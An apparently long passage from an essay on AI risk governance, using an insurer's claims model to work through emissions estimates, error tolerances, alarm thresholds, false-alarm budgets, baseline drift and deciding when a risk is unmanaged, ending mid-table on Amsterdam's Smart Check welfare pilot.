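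SCI for AI is the easier place to start. The insurer could calculate the user's score per claim from its compute logs, the carbon intensity of the grid and an estimate of hardware emissions. Buying carbon offsets doesn't improve the score, according to the Green Software Foundation's *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose*, so a better score should reflect a real reduction in emissions per claim. But the score is a rate, so tripling the number of claims would leave it unchanged.

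The Coalition for Sustainable AI recommends reporting both yearly emissions and emissions per unit of work. It also wants organisations to estimate their share of hardware that several systems use, even when the split is difficult. One option is to divide the hardware's manufacturing emissions according to how long each system uses it.

### What a customer can find out

An insurer that rents a model usually knows how many tokens it bought and what it paid. Llopis-Garcia sorts the available methods by the data they need:

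- **Money spent.** The customer multiplies its bill by average emissions for the computing industry. For AI, this gives 1.7 to 12.3 times as much as a physical estimate, and it can't reflect a change of model or region.
- **Messages or users.** The customer converts these into tokens using typical values.
- **Tokens.** The customer multiplies the number on its bill by an emissions factor for that class of model and region.
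- **The supplier's own figure for that customer.** This would be the most specific, but no major AI provider yet offers one with independent checks.

For a mid-sized model on an average grid, Llopis-Garcia's factor is 0.039 kg of CO2 equivalent per million tokens. If the insurer's assistant used 100 million tokens a month, its monthly emissions would be 3.9 kg. Nobody has tested the method against metered electricity, and the true figure could be quite different. Less efficient hardware and software would multiply the total by 2.8, to about 11 kg, and counting all the work of developing the model could also more than double it. Published estimates of energy per query are mostly higher, at 2.4 to 7.2 times the factor's energy for a mid-sized model.

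The choice of model and region matters even more, with a twelvefold difference between classes of model and a ninefold difference between regions. It is therefore important to know the exact model and where it runs, and a supplier that won't disclose the location withholds one of the most useful facts.

This uncertainty is less of a problem for spotting change than for stating the amount of harm. If the insurer uses the same method every month, it can still detect a doubling. But while the factor stays fixed, the carbon figure is only the token count multiplied by a constant, so it rises when the insurer uses the assistant more but doesn't change when the supplier moves to a dirtier grid or older chips. The insurer should therefore show a range, record which factor it used, and recalculate earlier months whenever the factor changes.

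### Who has to disclose what

Two EU laws require relevant disclosures, but neither guarantees the insurer the figures it needs. Llopis-Garcia describes both.

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive applies to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. These companies must publish their emissions, including those from each significant category of purchases, if climate change is material to their business. From the 2027 financial year, revised standards also include emissions from purchased cloud and data-centre services, where applicable. A large insurer could therefore have to report emissions from the computing it rents, but as a company-wide figure rather than for each model.

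The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document known or estimated energy consumption. They must make this documentation available to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, but not to customers. The requirement may not cover energy consumed in everyday use. Llopis-Garcia reads it as mainly about training and development, but acknowledges that the wording doesn't settle the question. An insurer that only uses such a model has no duty under this provision.

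Local communities can have just as much trouble getting data. According to Sultana and Ahmed, an Illinois bill that would have required very large data centres to report their water use every quarter failed in 2026. For now, the insurer's best way to get better figures is through its contract with the supplier.

### Harm near the data centre

A kilogram of CO2 has much the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, but using a litre of water does far more harm in a town with a shrinking aquifer than beside a large lake. Local harms therefore need their own indicators. If they were combined with carbon in a single score, low emissions from electricity could offset severe water depletion.

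**Water stress.** The usual measure, litres per kWh, doesn't reflect local water scarcity. Sultana and Ahmed cite an estimate that 40% of American data centres are in areas of high or extreme water stress. Scarcity where the electricity is generated matters too. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) found that for data centres in markets such as Dallas and Las Vegas, water stress was substantially higher at the power stations supplying them than at the data centres themselves.

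Annual totals can also hide peak demand. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) points out that public water systems plan around withdrawals, which are all the water a customer takes, and not just the part that evaporates. They also have to meet demand on the busiest days. A data centre that takes 10 million gallons a year averages about 27,000 a day, but it could need several times that in a heatwave, when other customers also need more water.

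Three projects in Illinois show how much the evidence on water use varies. In Yorkville, the projected water use of one campus went from 500,000 gallons a day to 310,000, then 350,000, then 42,500 after a change of cooling system. The city will charge penalties if the campus uses more than 71,400 gallons on any day. In DeKalb, the city caps Meta's data centre at 200,000 gallons a day and reads the meter itself, though its readings aren't public. A third project, in Sangamon County, had no public cap or metering arrangement when Sultana and Ahmed wrote. The meter in DeKalb provides much better evidence than a developer's forecast, even one backed by a penalty.

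The Sangamon County project would draw up to 600 megawatts. The local grid has to carry that load at the busiest hour, and a contract with a distant wind farm doesn't add capacity to the local lines. The relevant indicator is therefore peak demand compared with spare local capacity, not yearly consumption.

**Air quality.** People near data centres breathe exhaust from the backup generators. Google's direct emissions rose by 20% in 2025, partly because its backup generators burned more fuel, but direct emissions still made up less than 1% of its carbon footprint (ESG Dive). A carbon indicator would barely register such a change, so hours of generator use at each site would be more informative.

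**Noise** from cooling equipment has no agreed indicator yet. The Coalition for Sustainable AI lists it as a possible subject for future standards, if the methods prove mature enough. Until then, the obvious evidence is complaints from neighbours and noise readings at the site boundary.

The insurer can't calculate its own share of most of these harms, and 120 kWh a month is a negligible part of any large site's load. It can ask the supplier which sites process its claims, where those sites get their cooling water, and whether an independent party meters that water. If the supplier won't answer, the risk register should list local harm as unmeasured rather than low.

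### Should one insurer set a limit?

One argument against a limit is that the emissions are small. The claims model emits 576 kg of CO2 a year by the assumed figures, and Llopis-Garcia estimates 8.5 kg a year from AI at an example firm with 200 employees. Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, replies to Google's critics that the amounts per prompt are too small to matter. Staff who spend weeks refining such a figure could have re-reviewed more claims instead. A strict limit might even increase emissions if it moved claims to manual handling, since offices and commuting also cause emissions.

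The case for a limit is that if every organisation exempts itself because its share is tiny, nobody manages the total. Llopis-Garcia cites International Energy Agency projections that data centres' electricity use will roughly double between 2025 and 2030. Bahi calculates that a billion chat messages a day need only about 14 megawatts. But if a billion people each delegated ten tasks a day to agents and asked for 20 short answers, the power needed would be about 63 gigawatts, close to the average power of all the world's data centres in 2026.

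That argument shows that someone should limit the models' combined environmental harm, but not that every small model needs its own target. A government could limit the total more effectively by taxing carbon or regulating data centres.

A better reason for the insurer to set a limit is that it could switch to a system that uses much more energy. Replacing the claims model with an agent that used 150 Wh per claim would raise emissions from 48 kg to 1,200 kg a month. If the error rate also improved, only the emissions limit would prompt a review of whether the improvement was worth 25 times the emissions.

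The limit should cover all of the insurer's AI use, because the claims model may be a minor part of it. Llopis-Garcia estimates that 50 software developers using coding agents on a leading model cause 8.3 tonnes a year, about 14 times as much as the claims model. A rough estimate using cautious assumptions is enough for a single small model, as long as someone is required to repeat it when the model, the supplier or the number of claims changes substantially.

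## Setting the limits before launch

A tolerance is a judgment about how much harm is acceptable. Turning it into instructions that staff can follow when the monthly figures arrive requires a second judgment, about how much evidence should trigger action. If the insurer makes both judgments before launch, nobody has to decide what is acceptable while looking at a bad result.

### From a tolerance to an alarm

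The insurer accepts a true error rate of up to 10% across its 20,000 monthly claims. Staff can't observe that rate, only the errors they find in the 500 claims they re-review. Its analysts could therefore choose these values:

| | Value | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | True error rate of at most 10% | Managers accept the harm up to this level |
| Warning level | 50 errors in 500 claims (10%) | Someone must investigate |
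| Limit | 65 errors in 500 claims (13%) | Someone must reduce the risk or stop the use |
| Alarm rule | One reading a month, from 500 randomly chosen claims | A reading at the limit counts as strong evidence of a breach |

A model still at its 8% baseline would reach the warning level in about 6% of months and would almost never reach the limit. A model at exactly 10% would reach the limit in about 2% of months, and a model at 15% would reach it in about 91%.

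The alarm rule has to specify the sample size because a 13% error rate is stronger evidence in a larger sample. If the true rate is 10%, a sample of 500 claims has about a 2% chance of showing 13% or more, but a sample of 100 has a 20% chance. A larger sample also allows a limit closer to the tolerance. Staff re-review 1,500 claims a quarter, and a quarterly limit of 175 errors (11.7%) gives the same 2% false-alarm rate. A model with a true error rate of 12%, which is outside the tolerance, would reach the monthly limit of 13% in only about a quarter of months but the quarterly limit in about two-thirds of quarters. It makes sense to use both limits.

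Confusing the tolerance with the limit can lead to needless restrictions or too many errors. If managers used 10% as the limit, they would face a better than even chance of having to restrict an unchanged model within a year. If they used 13% as the tolerance, they would accept a true error rate of 12%, which means 400 more wrong decisions a month than they had agreed to.

In banking, for example, a bank's risk model estimates a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors count the days when losses exceed the estimate, called exceptions, over 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce two or three. Five to nine exceptions put the bank in an amber zone, and ten or more put it in a red zone. According to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, an accurate model has a 10.8% chance of producing at least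 five exceptions. A poor model, with exceptions on 3% of days, has a 12.8% chance of producing fewer than five. Raising the cut-off to ten would almost eliminate false alarms but miss that poor model 77.9% of the time. The Committee therefore rejected a single threshold.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* sets out the consequences of each zone. A bank in the amber zone must hold more capital, and the amount grows with the number of exceptions. In the red zone, the supervisor raises the requirement further or may ban the model. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by losing data. The insurer could similarly treat any month with fewer than 500 completed reviews as a warning.

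### Ways to set a tolerance

Where the law sets a maximum, the tolerance can't exceed it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of US aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A legal maximum has public authority behind it and applies equally to competitors. But no law sets a maximum error rate for the insurer's claims, and a legal threshold can be much too loose, as the four-fifths rule would be for group B.

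The insurer could instead require the model to do no worse than the process it replaced. European transport regulation has a similar principle, known by its French acronym GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. If claims handlers used to get 11% of decisions wrong, a 10% ceiling would be easy to defend. This avoids holding the model to a standard that people never met. However, someone has to measure the old process before it disappears, using the same reviewers and definitions that will be used for the model. If the old process was poor, the limit will also be too lenient. An overall comparison can also hide a transfer of harm, because fewer delays for group A could offset more delays for group B.

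A cost-benefit calculation requires managers to estimate the cost of an error in money. Suppose the model saves £50,000 a month at its baseline error rate and each additional wrong decision does £60 of harm. The saving would cover about 830 more errors a month, which suggests tolerating a rise of about 4 percentage points in the error rate. If each error does £150 of harm, the break-even point falls to 1.7 points. The limit therefore depends on a figure that people can reasonably dispute, such as the cost to a customer of a six-week wait after a house fire. Ziosi and colleagues note that the method is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high and some harms are hard to quantify. Fairness is also a problem, because the insurer keeps the savings while its customers bear the delays.

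Costs are more useful for deciding how far to reduce a risk that is already below the ceiling. Many industries follow the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which requires an organisation to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This stops people from treating a tolerance as an allowance to use up, though critics call the principle vague. If the error rate is 9% and a cheap fix is available, the insurer should make it.

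Consulting customers involves the people who bear the harm. They may know, for example, that someone could lose their job after a second week without a car. But consultation takes time, volunteers may not be typical, and few people have a view on whether 2 points is better than 3. It is better to ask how long a wait has to be before it becomes serious, or whether a wrongful delay is worse than a small rise in premiums. Customers' answers could justify a stricter tolerance for some claims. Koessler and colleagues report that American oil and gas facilities face stricter thresholds for risks to people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

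The insurer's 2-point tolerance is measured from the baseline. This kind is the easiest to monitor because staff measured the baseline themselves, but it doesn't show whether the baseline itself was acceptable. A model with a 20% error rate at approval would get a ceiling of 22%.

None of these methods is enough alone, and I would be wary of a tolerance based only on cost-benefit analysis or only on the baseline. A sensible combination is to use the legal maximum and the old process as upper bounds, decide through consultation which errors matter most, and express the resulting limit as a distance from the baseline so that staff can monitor it.

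### Who should have the final word

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk society should accept. Companies have an incentive to accept more risk because they receive much of the benefit while other people bear much of the harm. But for most models, including the insurer's, regulators have not set a figure for acceptable risk.

The insurer's board should set the tolerance, after hearing from customers and from a risk officer whose pay doesn't depend on the model's savings. Analysts should set the warning level, limit and alarm rule, because these depend on sample sizes and error probabilities. Neither group should loosen the other's values, whether the board wants to avoid an awkward alarm or the analysts have noisy data. Both should record and date their reasons before launch.

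### The price of a late alarm

If the error rate rises from 8% to 15%, each month of delay means 1,400 more wrong decisions than at the baseline. The insurer can use this figure to work out what extra labels are worth.

The most cautious test described earlier needs about four months of labels to detect this rise. Doubling the re-review to 1,000 claims a month would cut the wait to two months and avoid 2,800 wrong decisions. But the insurer has to pay for the extra reviews even in months when errors haven't risen. If such a rise happens once every three years, the insurer would need 18,000 extra reviews over that period, or about six for each wrong decision avoided.

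With the exact binomial bounds, which need fewer than 300 labels, the same 18,000 reviews would save only about nine days and prevent only about 420 wrong decisions, or one for about every 43 reviews. The insurer should therefore improve the test before it buys more labels.

The organization can also collect the extra labels only when a warning occurs. If each warning triggered another 500 re-reviews, a model whose performance had not changed would trigger fewer than one extra round a year on average. The extra claims need to be drawn as a separate random sample, and their limit needs to account for this being a second test.

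### The false-alarm budget

Suppose the insurer reads 30 indicators every week, and each reading has a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm. Even if every risk stays within tolerance, the insurer should expect 30 × 52 × 0.05 = 78 false alarms a year. At half a day each, investigating them would take 39 working days, and staff would probably start to ignore them. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that balancing sensitivity against the burden of frequent alerts may become harder as AI systems grow.

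The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Bonferroni, divides the 5% among the 30 indicators. Each then has a 0.17% chance of a false alarm at each weekly check, and the expected total falls to 2.6 a year. However, the correction also delays detection. If a problem raises a reading by twice its usual random variation, the correction lowers the weekly chance of detecting it from 64% to 17% and lengthens the average wait from under two weeks to almost six.

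The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it controls the expected share of alarms that are false. For each indicator, analysts calculate a p-value, the chance of a reading at least this bad if the risk were within tolerance. They then do the following:

1. Choose an acceptable share of false alarms, such as 20%.
2. Sort the 30 p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the smallest with 20% × 1/30 (0.67%), the next with 20% × 2/30 (1.33%), and so on.
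4. Find the last p-value that is below its threshold, and raise an alarm for that indicator and all those before it.

If the smallest p-values were 0.4%, 1.1%, 1.8% and 6%, this method would raise three alarms, whereas Bonferroni's would raise none. The guarantee holds when the indicators are independent and under some forms of dependence. It applies to each week's batch separately, so the insurer still has to count the false alarms over a year.

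An easier option is to raise an alarm only after two bad readings in a row. If random variation is independent from week to week, this leaves about four false alarms a year but delays every alarm by at least a week. Reading the indicators monthly instead would leave 18 false alarms a year. Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question.

The insurer can set different false-alarm rates for different indicators. If it allows 12 false alarms a year, it could keep the 5% rate for three indicators of severe harm, such as delays to claims for burnt-down houses. Those three would produce about eight false alarms a year, leaving four for the other 27 indicators, at a rate of 0.3% each.

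Whether a false alarm is acceptable depends on what people do in response. Suppose an investigation costs £2,000. At £60 per wrong decision, a month at a 15% error rate costs £84,000, so investigating is worthwhile even if the chance of a real problem is only one in 40. Stopping the model by mistake would delay payments to many customers. Almost 16,000 got their money at once in the month used to compare the two groups, and most of them would have had to wait. The insurer should therefore accept frequent false warnings but few false stops. The exception is harm that nobody can undo. If the assistant may be revealing other customers' medical details, for example, it is better to switch it off even on weak evidence.

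More sensitive alarms won't catch everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Teams that reduce false alarms would do well to use some of the time saved to read complaints.

### When the baseline moves

An organisation can stay within its tolerance on paper by measuring from a new baseline every quarter. Suppose the insurer does this while its true error rate rises by one point a quarter:

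| End of quarter | True error rate | Rise since last quarter | Rise since approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 2 | 10% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 3 | 11% | 1 point | 3 points |
| 4 | 12% | 1 point | 4 points |

The quarterly rise in the error rate never exceeds the 2-point tolerance, but by the end of the year the model makes 800 more wrong decisions a month than it did at approval. Comparing each quarter with a fixed baseline would show the breach in the third quarter.

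The standard a model must meet can slowly decline without anyone intending to deceive, because each retrained model needs its own baseline. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this problem under the name "bio-creep" in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). The term comes from drug trials, where each new drug can pass as about as good as the last while the standard slips.

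In one simulation, a manufacturer repeatedly proposed updates to a diagnostic model. Each update was 2.5 percentage points worse at either detecting disease or correctly identifying healthy patients, and 1.25 points better at the other. The approval rule allowed a loss of up to 5 points on one measure if the other improved. When the rule compared each update only with the last approved version, the model ended up much worse on both measures. The decline was controlled when the rule compared each update with every earlier approved version and limited the error rate across the whole series of tests.

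Feng and colleagues designed that sequence to cause a decline and assumed the patients stayed the same. In another simulation, where the updates alternated between better and worse, comparing each one with the last version gave the best average performance. The stricter rules can also hold back good updates. When every proposed update was a large improvement, one of the stricter rules produced a final model about 4% worse than the looser rule's.

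If the insurer compares new versions only with the original model, it can miss a decline from one version to the next. An update could cut the error rate to 6%, for example, and the next could raise it to 10% and still meet the original ceiling. The insurer should therefore use a new baseline to detect changes in each new version, but keep the 10% ceiling, lower it after a lasting improvement, and allow only the board to raise it.

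### How far AI developers use numbers

The best evidence on how companies write such limits concerns catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models, such as help with biological weapons. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria taken mainly from risk management in other industries. A policy scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the practice, 25% if it covered the practice with limited information, and 100% if it fully met the criterion. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

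| Developer | Tolerance in words | Tolerance partly in numbers | Numerical thresholds for risk indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| G42 | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 25% |
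| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 0% |

All 12 companies scored 0% for setting a risk tolerance fully in numbers, which requires both a severity of harm and an acceptable probability of it. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't define what probability of it would be acceptable. Google DeepMind scored 10% for consulting the public or regulators about the tolerance, and the others scored 0%.

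Some developers removed numbers they had already published. Google DeepMind's policy once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration, but a later version refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". xAI's final policy dropped specific thresholds that had appeared in a draft. Grok 4, released a month before the final policy, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

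A few policies also tie safeguards to what competitors do. The Anthropic policy in the study said the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without them, though it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which risk rises across the industry while each developer looks acceptable compared with its competitors. However, Stelling and colleagues cite an industry body's concern that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage.

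The scores measure what companies publish, so a company with good internal limits could score badly. They also involve judgment, and SaferAI, which produced the study, had helped write G42's policy. Even so, strict marking is unlikely to explain twelve zeros on the same criterion. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its policy in the table, with a long public explanation, and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

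### Numbers, words and proxies

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons to set numerical limits on risk. A limit chosen in advance makes it harder to decide afterwards that a bad result was acceptable, and it ties a risk estimate to an action. A common unit lets an organisation treat different risks consistently. A numerical limit also leaves people free to find the cheapest way to meet it.

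The main objection is that some risks can't be estimated well enough. To show with 95% confidence that an event affects fewer than one claim in a million, the insurer would need about three million claims without a single case. At 20,000 claims a month, that would take more than 12 years, even if staff checked every claim. Experts can estimate the risk instead, but a precise-looking figure may hide how little anyone knows. A strict limit also gives the organisation a reason to produce a low estimate. Contested harms are hard to set limits for even when they can be measured. An insurer can count delays in group B, but it can't tell from the count how much unfairness is acceptable, or whether quicker payments elsewhere can make up for it.

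For the most capable AI models, Koessler and colleagues propose that the developer first state how much risk is acceptable, then work out which model capabilities would push the risk above that level. The developer would base day-to-day decisions mainly on limits for those capabilities, because capabilities are easier to test than risk is to estimate. Risk estimates would help set the limits but wouldn't be the only basis for them.

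The insurer could do the same for privacy breaches by its assistant. The board would state that it accepts almost no disclosures of medical details. Since disclosures should be too rare to track as a rate, the insurer would set a limit on how often the assistant opens a file unrelated to the customer's claim. One confirmed disclosure would also count as reaching the limit.

A proxy limit is useful only if the proxy tracks the harm. If a software update let the assistant see medical details without opening a file, the count would stay low while the risk rose. The insurer should write down why it expects the count to rise with the risk, check this after every major change, and leave a safety margin. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires such a margin to cover later changes in a model, weaknesses in testing and safeguards that fail, but Ziosi and colleagues report that developers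 often leave it out.

The case for using a number is much stronger for ordinary claims errors, because the insurer sees dozens of them every month and can check its estimates against new labels.

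## Deciding when a risk has become unmanaged

When an alarm goes off, someone at the insurer has to judge whether the risk is still under control. Two people looking at the same evidence should reach the same answer, so they need a common test. A workable one is that a risk is managed only while:

- current evidence shows that it is within tolerance;
- its controls work;
- a named person owns it.

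If any of these conditions fails, the risk is unmanaged. Whoever wants to keep the model running must therefore show that all of them hold, even if nobody has shown that the risk is too high.

### How control is lost

The obvious case is an indicator that reaches its limit, such as 65 errors in the 500 claims that staff re-review each month.

A control can also fail while the model stays the same. Suppose investigators normally clear a wrongly delayed claim within ten days. If half of them leave and the wait grows to six weeks, each mistake does far more harm, but the error rate is still 8%.

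Evidence can become out of date even when no measurement has crossed a limit. Suppose a storm hits in June and the insurer moves its reviewers from checking the model's decisions to clearing the backlog of claims. The last re-review found 41 errors, so the dashboard stays green all summer. By the end of September, the model has decided 80,000 claims that nobody has checked. If its error rate rose to 15% in June, it has made 4,000 more wrong decisions than the 10% ceiling allows. If the rate stayed at 8%, it is still within the ceiling. The insurer can't tell which happened, so the risk is unmanaged either way.

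Each indicator's readings should therefore expire after a set period. Two months would suit the monthly re-review, because it allows for one late batch. A reading also expires when the supplier replaces the model it describes. Even recent readings can fail to cover a particular harm. If the link to the group records breaks, the insurer will still get an overall error rate every month, but not one for group B.

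Finally, someone may discover a harm that nobody listed, such as a sales team using the model's suspicion scores to decide whom to offer a renewal. This harm has no indicator, tolerance or owner, so it is unmanaged from the day someone finds it. Near misses can reveal such harms early. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. They add that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses. An insurer that recorded only what it must report by law would have no record of a clerk stopping a letter about one customer's illness before it went to another customer.

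### Residual and unforeseen risk in ISO and NIST

ISO/IEC 42001 requires designated managers to accept the residual risk. ISO 31000 recommends keeping this risk under review because risks can emerge or change with an organisation's circumstances. NIST recommends disclosing the residual risk to those who buy or use the system. It also recommends having response plans ready for unforeseen risks, with a way to deactivate the system.

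The test above is stricter about missing evidence than NIST's guidance. NIST lists five situations in which an organisation may need to bypass or switch off a system, such as when it detects a risk above tolerance or when a fix is beyond its capacity. All of them except the end of a system's planned life involve a problem that somebody has already identified. An insurer that stopped checking in June would be ignoring NIST's advice to monitor regularly, but wouldn't be in any of the five situations.

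### From an alarm to a decision

Suppose the March re-review finds 68 errors, which is above the limit. The owner of the risk then takes these steps in order:

1. Rule out a data fault. Save the logs first so that nobody overwrites them. Then check whether the sample was random, whether reviewers had new instructions, and whether the records match the claims. Two days should be enough. Finding a fault doesn't clear the risk, because the insurer then has no valid reading for March.
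2. Confirm on fresh cases. Re-review another 500 random claims, because checking the same ones again would repeat any bad luck in the draw. The insurer could count 60 errors or more as confirmation. A model with a true error rate of 15% would reach that number about 97% of the time, and a model at exactly 10% about 8% of the time.
3. Estimate how many people the problem affects, and how badly. Use the fresh sample, because the March figure triggered the alarm by being high and so probably overstates the problem. If the fresh sample contains 66 errors, the model is making about 2,640 wrong decisions a month, with a plausible range of 2,050 to 3,230. If 44 of the 66 are wrongful delays, about 1,760 customers a month are waiting needlessly. Then find out how many of them have lost a home and how many a windscreen.
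4. Check whether the harm is continuing. Version stamps may show when it began and whether a later update ended it. Customers already in the queue will still be waiting even if the model has recovered.
5. Decide. The owner declares the risk managed or unmanaged and, if it is unmanaged, chooses a response and a deadline.
6. Record the reasons, including the evidence available at the time, the options the owner rejected and any disagreement. A decision to do nothing needs reasons too.

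The owner must not use the second step to postpone action. Once the limit is reached, the owner has to reduce the risk, so unless there was a data fault, the risk is unmanaged from the day of the March reading. The fresh sample helps the owner decide how strongly to respond. At the warning level, the owner can wait for the fresh sample before restricting anything.

The scale is harder to estimate when a fault recurs. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to count repeats of the same failure as one incident or many. The insurer can avoid most of this difficulty by counting affected customers instead of incidents.

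### Acting before confirmation

Reviewing a fresh sample might take two weeks, which is too long for some harms. The insurer should act at once if the harm is irreversible, as when the assistant reveals medical details, or if each case is severe, as when a family has nowhere to live after a fire. It should also act at once if the harm spreads quickly, as when an agent sends thousands of wrong letters overnight, or if the victims can't see the harm and so can't complain about it.

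When to act also depends on the drawbacks of the first step. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a system that continually estimates and regulates an AI system's risk. In their worked example, an assistant tells a clinician that two medicines need no special monitoring when taken together. Before anyone has established whether this is wrong, the system disables a poorly documented source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give another confident answer. They justify acting early on the grounds that the step is reversible, targets the most likely cause and limits the damage if the answer was wrong.

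The insurer can do a rough calculation. At £60 per wrong decision, two weeks at a 15% error rate cost about £39,000 more than two weeks at the baseline. If a temporary restriction costs £10,000 and would prevent all of that harm, acting first is worthwhile when the chance of a real problem is above about one in four. If it would prevent only half of the harm, the chance has to be above about one in two.

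### Declaring the risk managed again

One reading below the limit is too little evidence to close a case. A model with a true error rate of 12%, which is outside the tolerance, would stay below 65 errors in about three-quarters of months. An unusually high reading also tends to be followed by a lower one, even if nobody has fixed anything.

The rule for closing a case should therefore be stricter than the rule for raising the alarm. Before the alarm, the insurer had 5,000 checked claims from the approval test as evidence that the model was within tolerance, and each monthly reading only had to be consistent with them. After a breach, that test is no longer good evidence of how the model performs, so the new readings must be enough on their own to show that it is back within tolerance.

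The insurer could, for example, require no more than 130 errors in 1,500 new, randomly selected claims, or 8.7%. A model with a true error rate of 10% would pass about 5% of the time, and one at 12% would almost never pass. A model that had returned to 8% would pass about 84% of the time, so the rule would keep roughly one in six recovered models restricted for longer than necessary. Reviewing the claims at the usual pace would take three months, which is a good reason to pay for extra reviews.

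The owner should also confirm that the controls work and that the fix hasn't harmed group B. NIST recommends setting criteria for redeployment, and the insurer should write them before launch, because after an incident almost everyone will want the model back in use.

### When indicators conflict

Suppose an update cuts wrong decisions from 1,600 to 1,400 a month. They fall from 1,440 to 1,200 in group A but rise from 160 to 200 in group B. The overall error rate falls to 7%, while group B's rises from 8% to 10%. If the resulting gap exceeds the limit for unequal treatment, that risk is unmanaged despite the lower overall rate, because better decisions about other people do not help group B's customers.

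Withdrawing the update brings back 200 mistakes a month. I don't think that justifies keeping it, but it is a good reason to search quickly for whatever went wrong in group B.

A fix for one harm can also increase another. Suppose an AI agent double-checks the 4,080 claims a month that the model would send to investigation, using 150 Wh for each. This adds about 245 kg of CO2 to the model's 48 kg. If the agent prevents half of the 840 wrongful delays, it emits about 0.6 kg for each one prevented, roughly what a petrol car emits in three or four kilometres. Most people would accept that. Total emissions would still probably exceed a limit based on the old system, and staff will learn to ignore the alarm if the limit stays the same, so the board should raise it and record why.

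### One score or several limits

A single risk score may not settle such conflicts, because a good result in one place can hide a bad one elsewhere. It is still useful because managers can read it at a glance, and it can reveal trouble when several indicators are bad but none has reached its limit.

CENTRY divides risk among three sources (data, hardware and models) and sets a threshold for each. In the medication example, the data source gets a risk rating of 0.977 against a threshold of 0.3. Hardware and the model get 0.011 and 0.036, each with a threshold of 0.2. The three thresholds add up to 0.7, so ratings of 0.6, 0.02 and 0.02 would pass a check on the total even though the data rating is twice its threshold. Banerjee and Raju therefore also require each source to stay within its own threshold.

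The paper proves many results about CENTRY under stated assumptions, but it doesn't test CENTRY on a real system, and the numbers in its example are invented. CENTRY also doesn't break its ratings down by demographic group. For the insurer, a rating for "data" would be a clue to the cause of a problem, but it wouldn't show whether honest customers were waiting.

Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, sorts systems into five states: deployable, restricted, reassessment required, escalated governance and blocked. A supporting score starts at 1 and falls as four quantities increase: disagreement between fairness measures, the gap between groups in false positives, the gap in false negatives, and sensitivity to small changes in the cut-off. Alsayed chose the weights for these quantities by judgment.

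With equal weights, a system with values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.05 scores 0.85, the same as a system with 0.15 on all four, even though the first has a 40-point gap in false positives. The formula also has no term for the overall error rate, so a model that was wrong equally often in every group could get a perfect score. Alsayed warns against using the score alone. The evaluation used facial recognition systems to examine how cut-offs, group differences and attempted fixes affect the assessment, while healthcare was discussed but not evaluated.

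The five states are more useful to the insurer than the score. The insurer could give every risk a state and let the worst state determine what the model may do. It should use separate limits to decide when to act, and a combined score could help staff choose which unmanaged risk to deal with first. The insurer could also require a review whenever three indicators of the same harm are at their warning levels, to catch trouble spread across several indicators.

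### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

Amsterdam had to make this kind of judgment about Smart Check, a model that screened welfare applications and flagged some for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated. The model used 15 characteristics, which did not include nationality, sex or age. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

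The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-investigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the model with the city's cooperation, published these results:

| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
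| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

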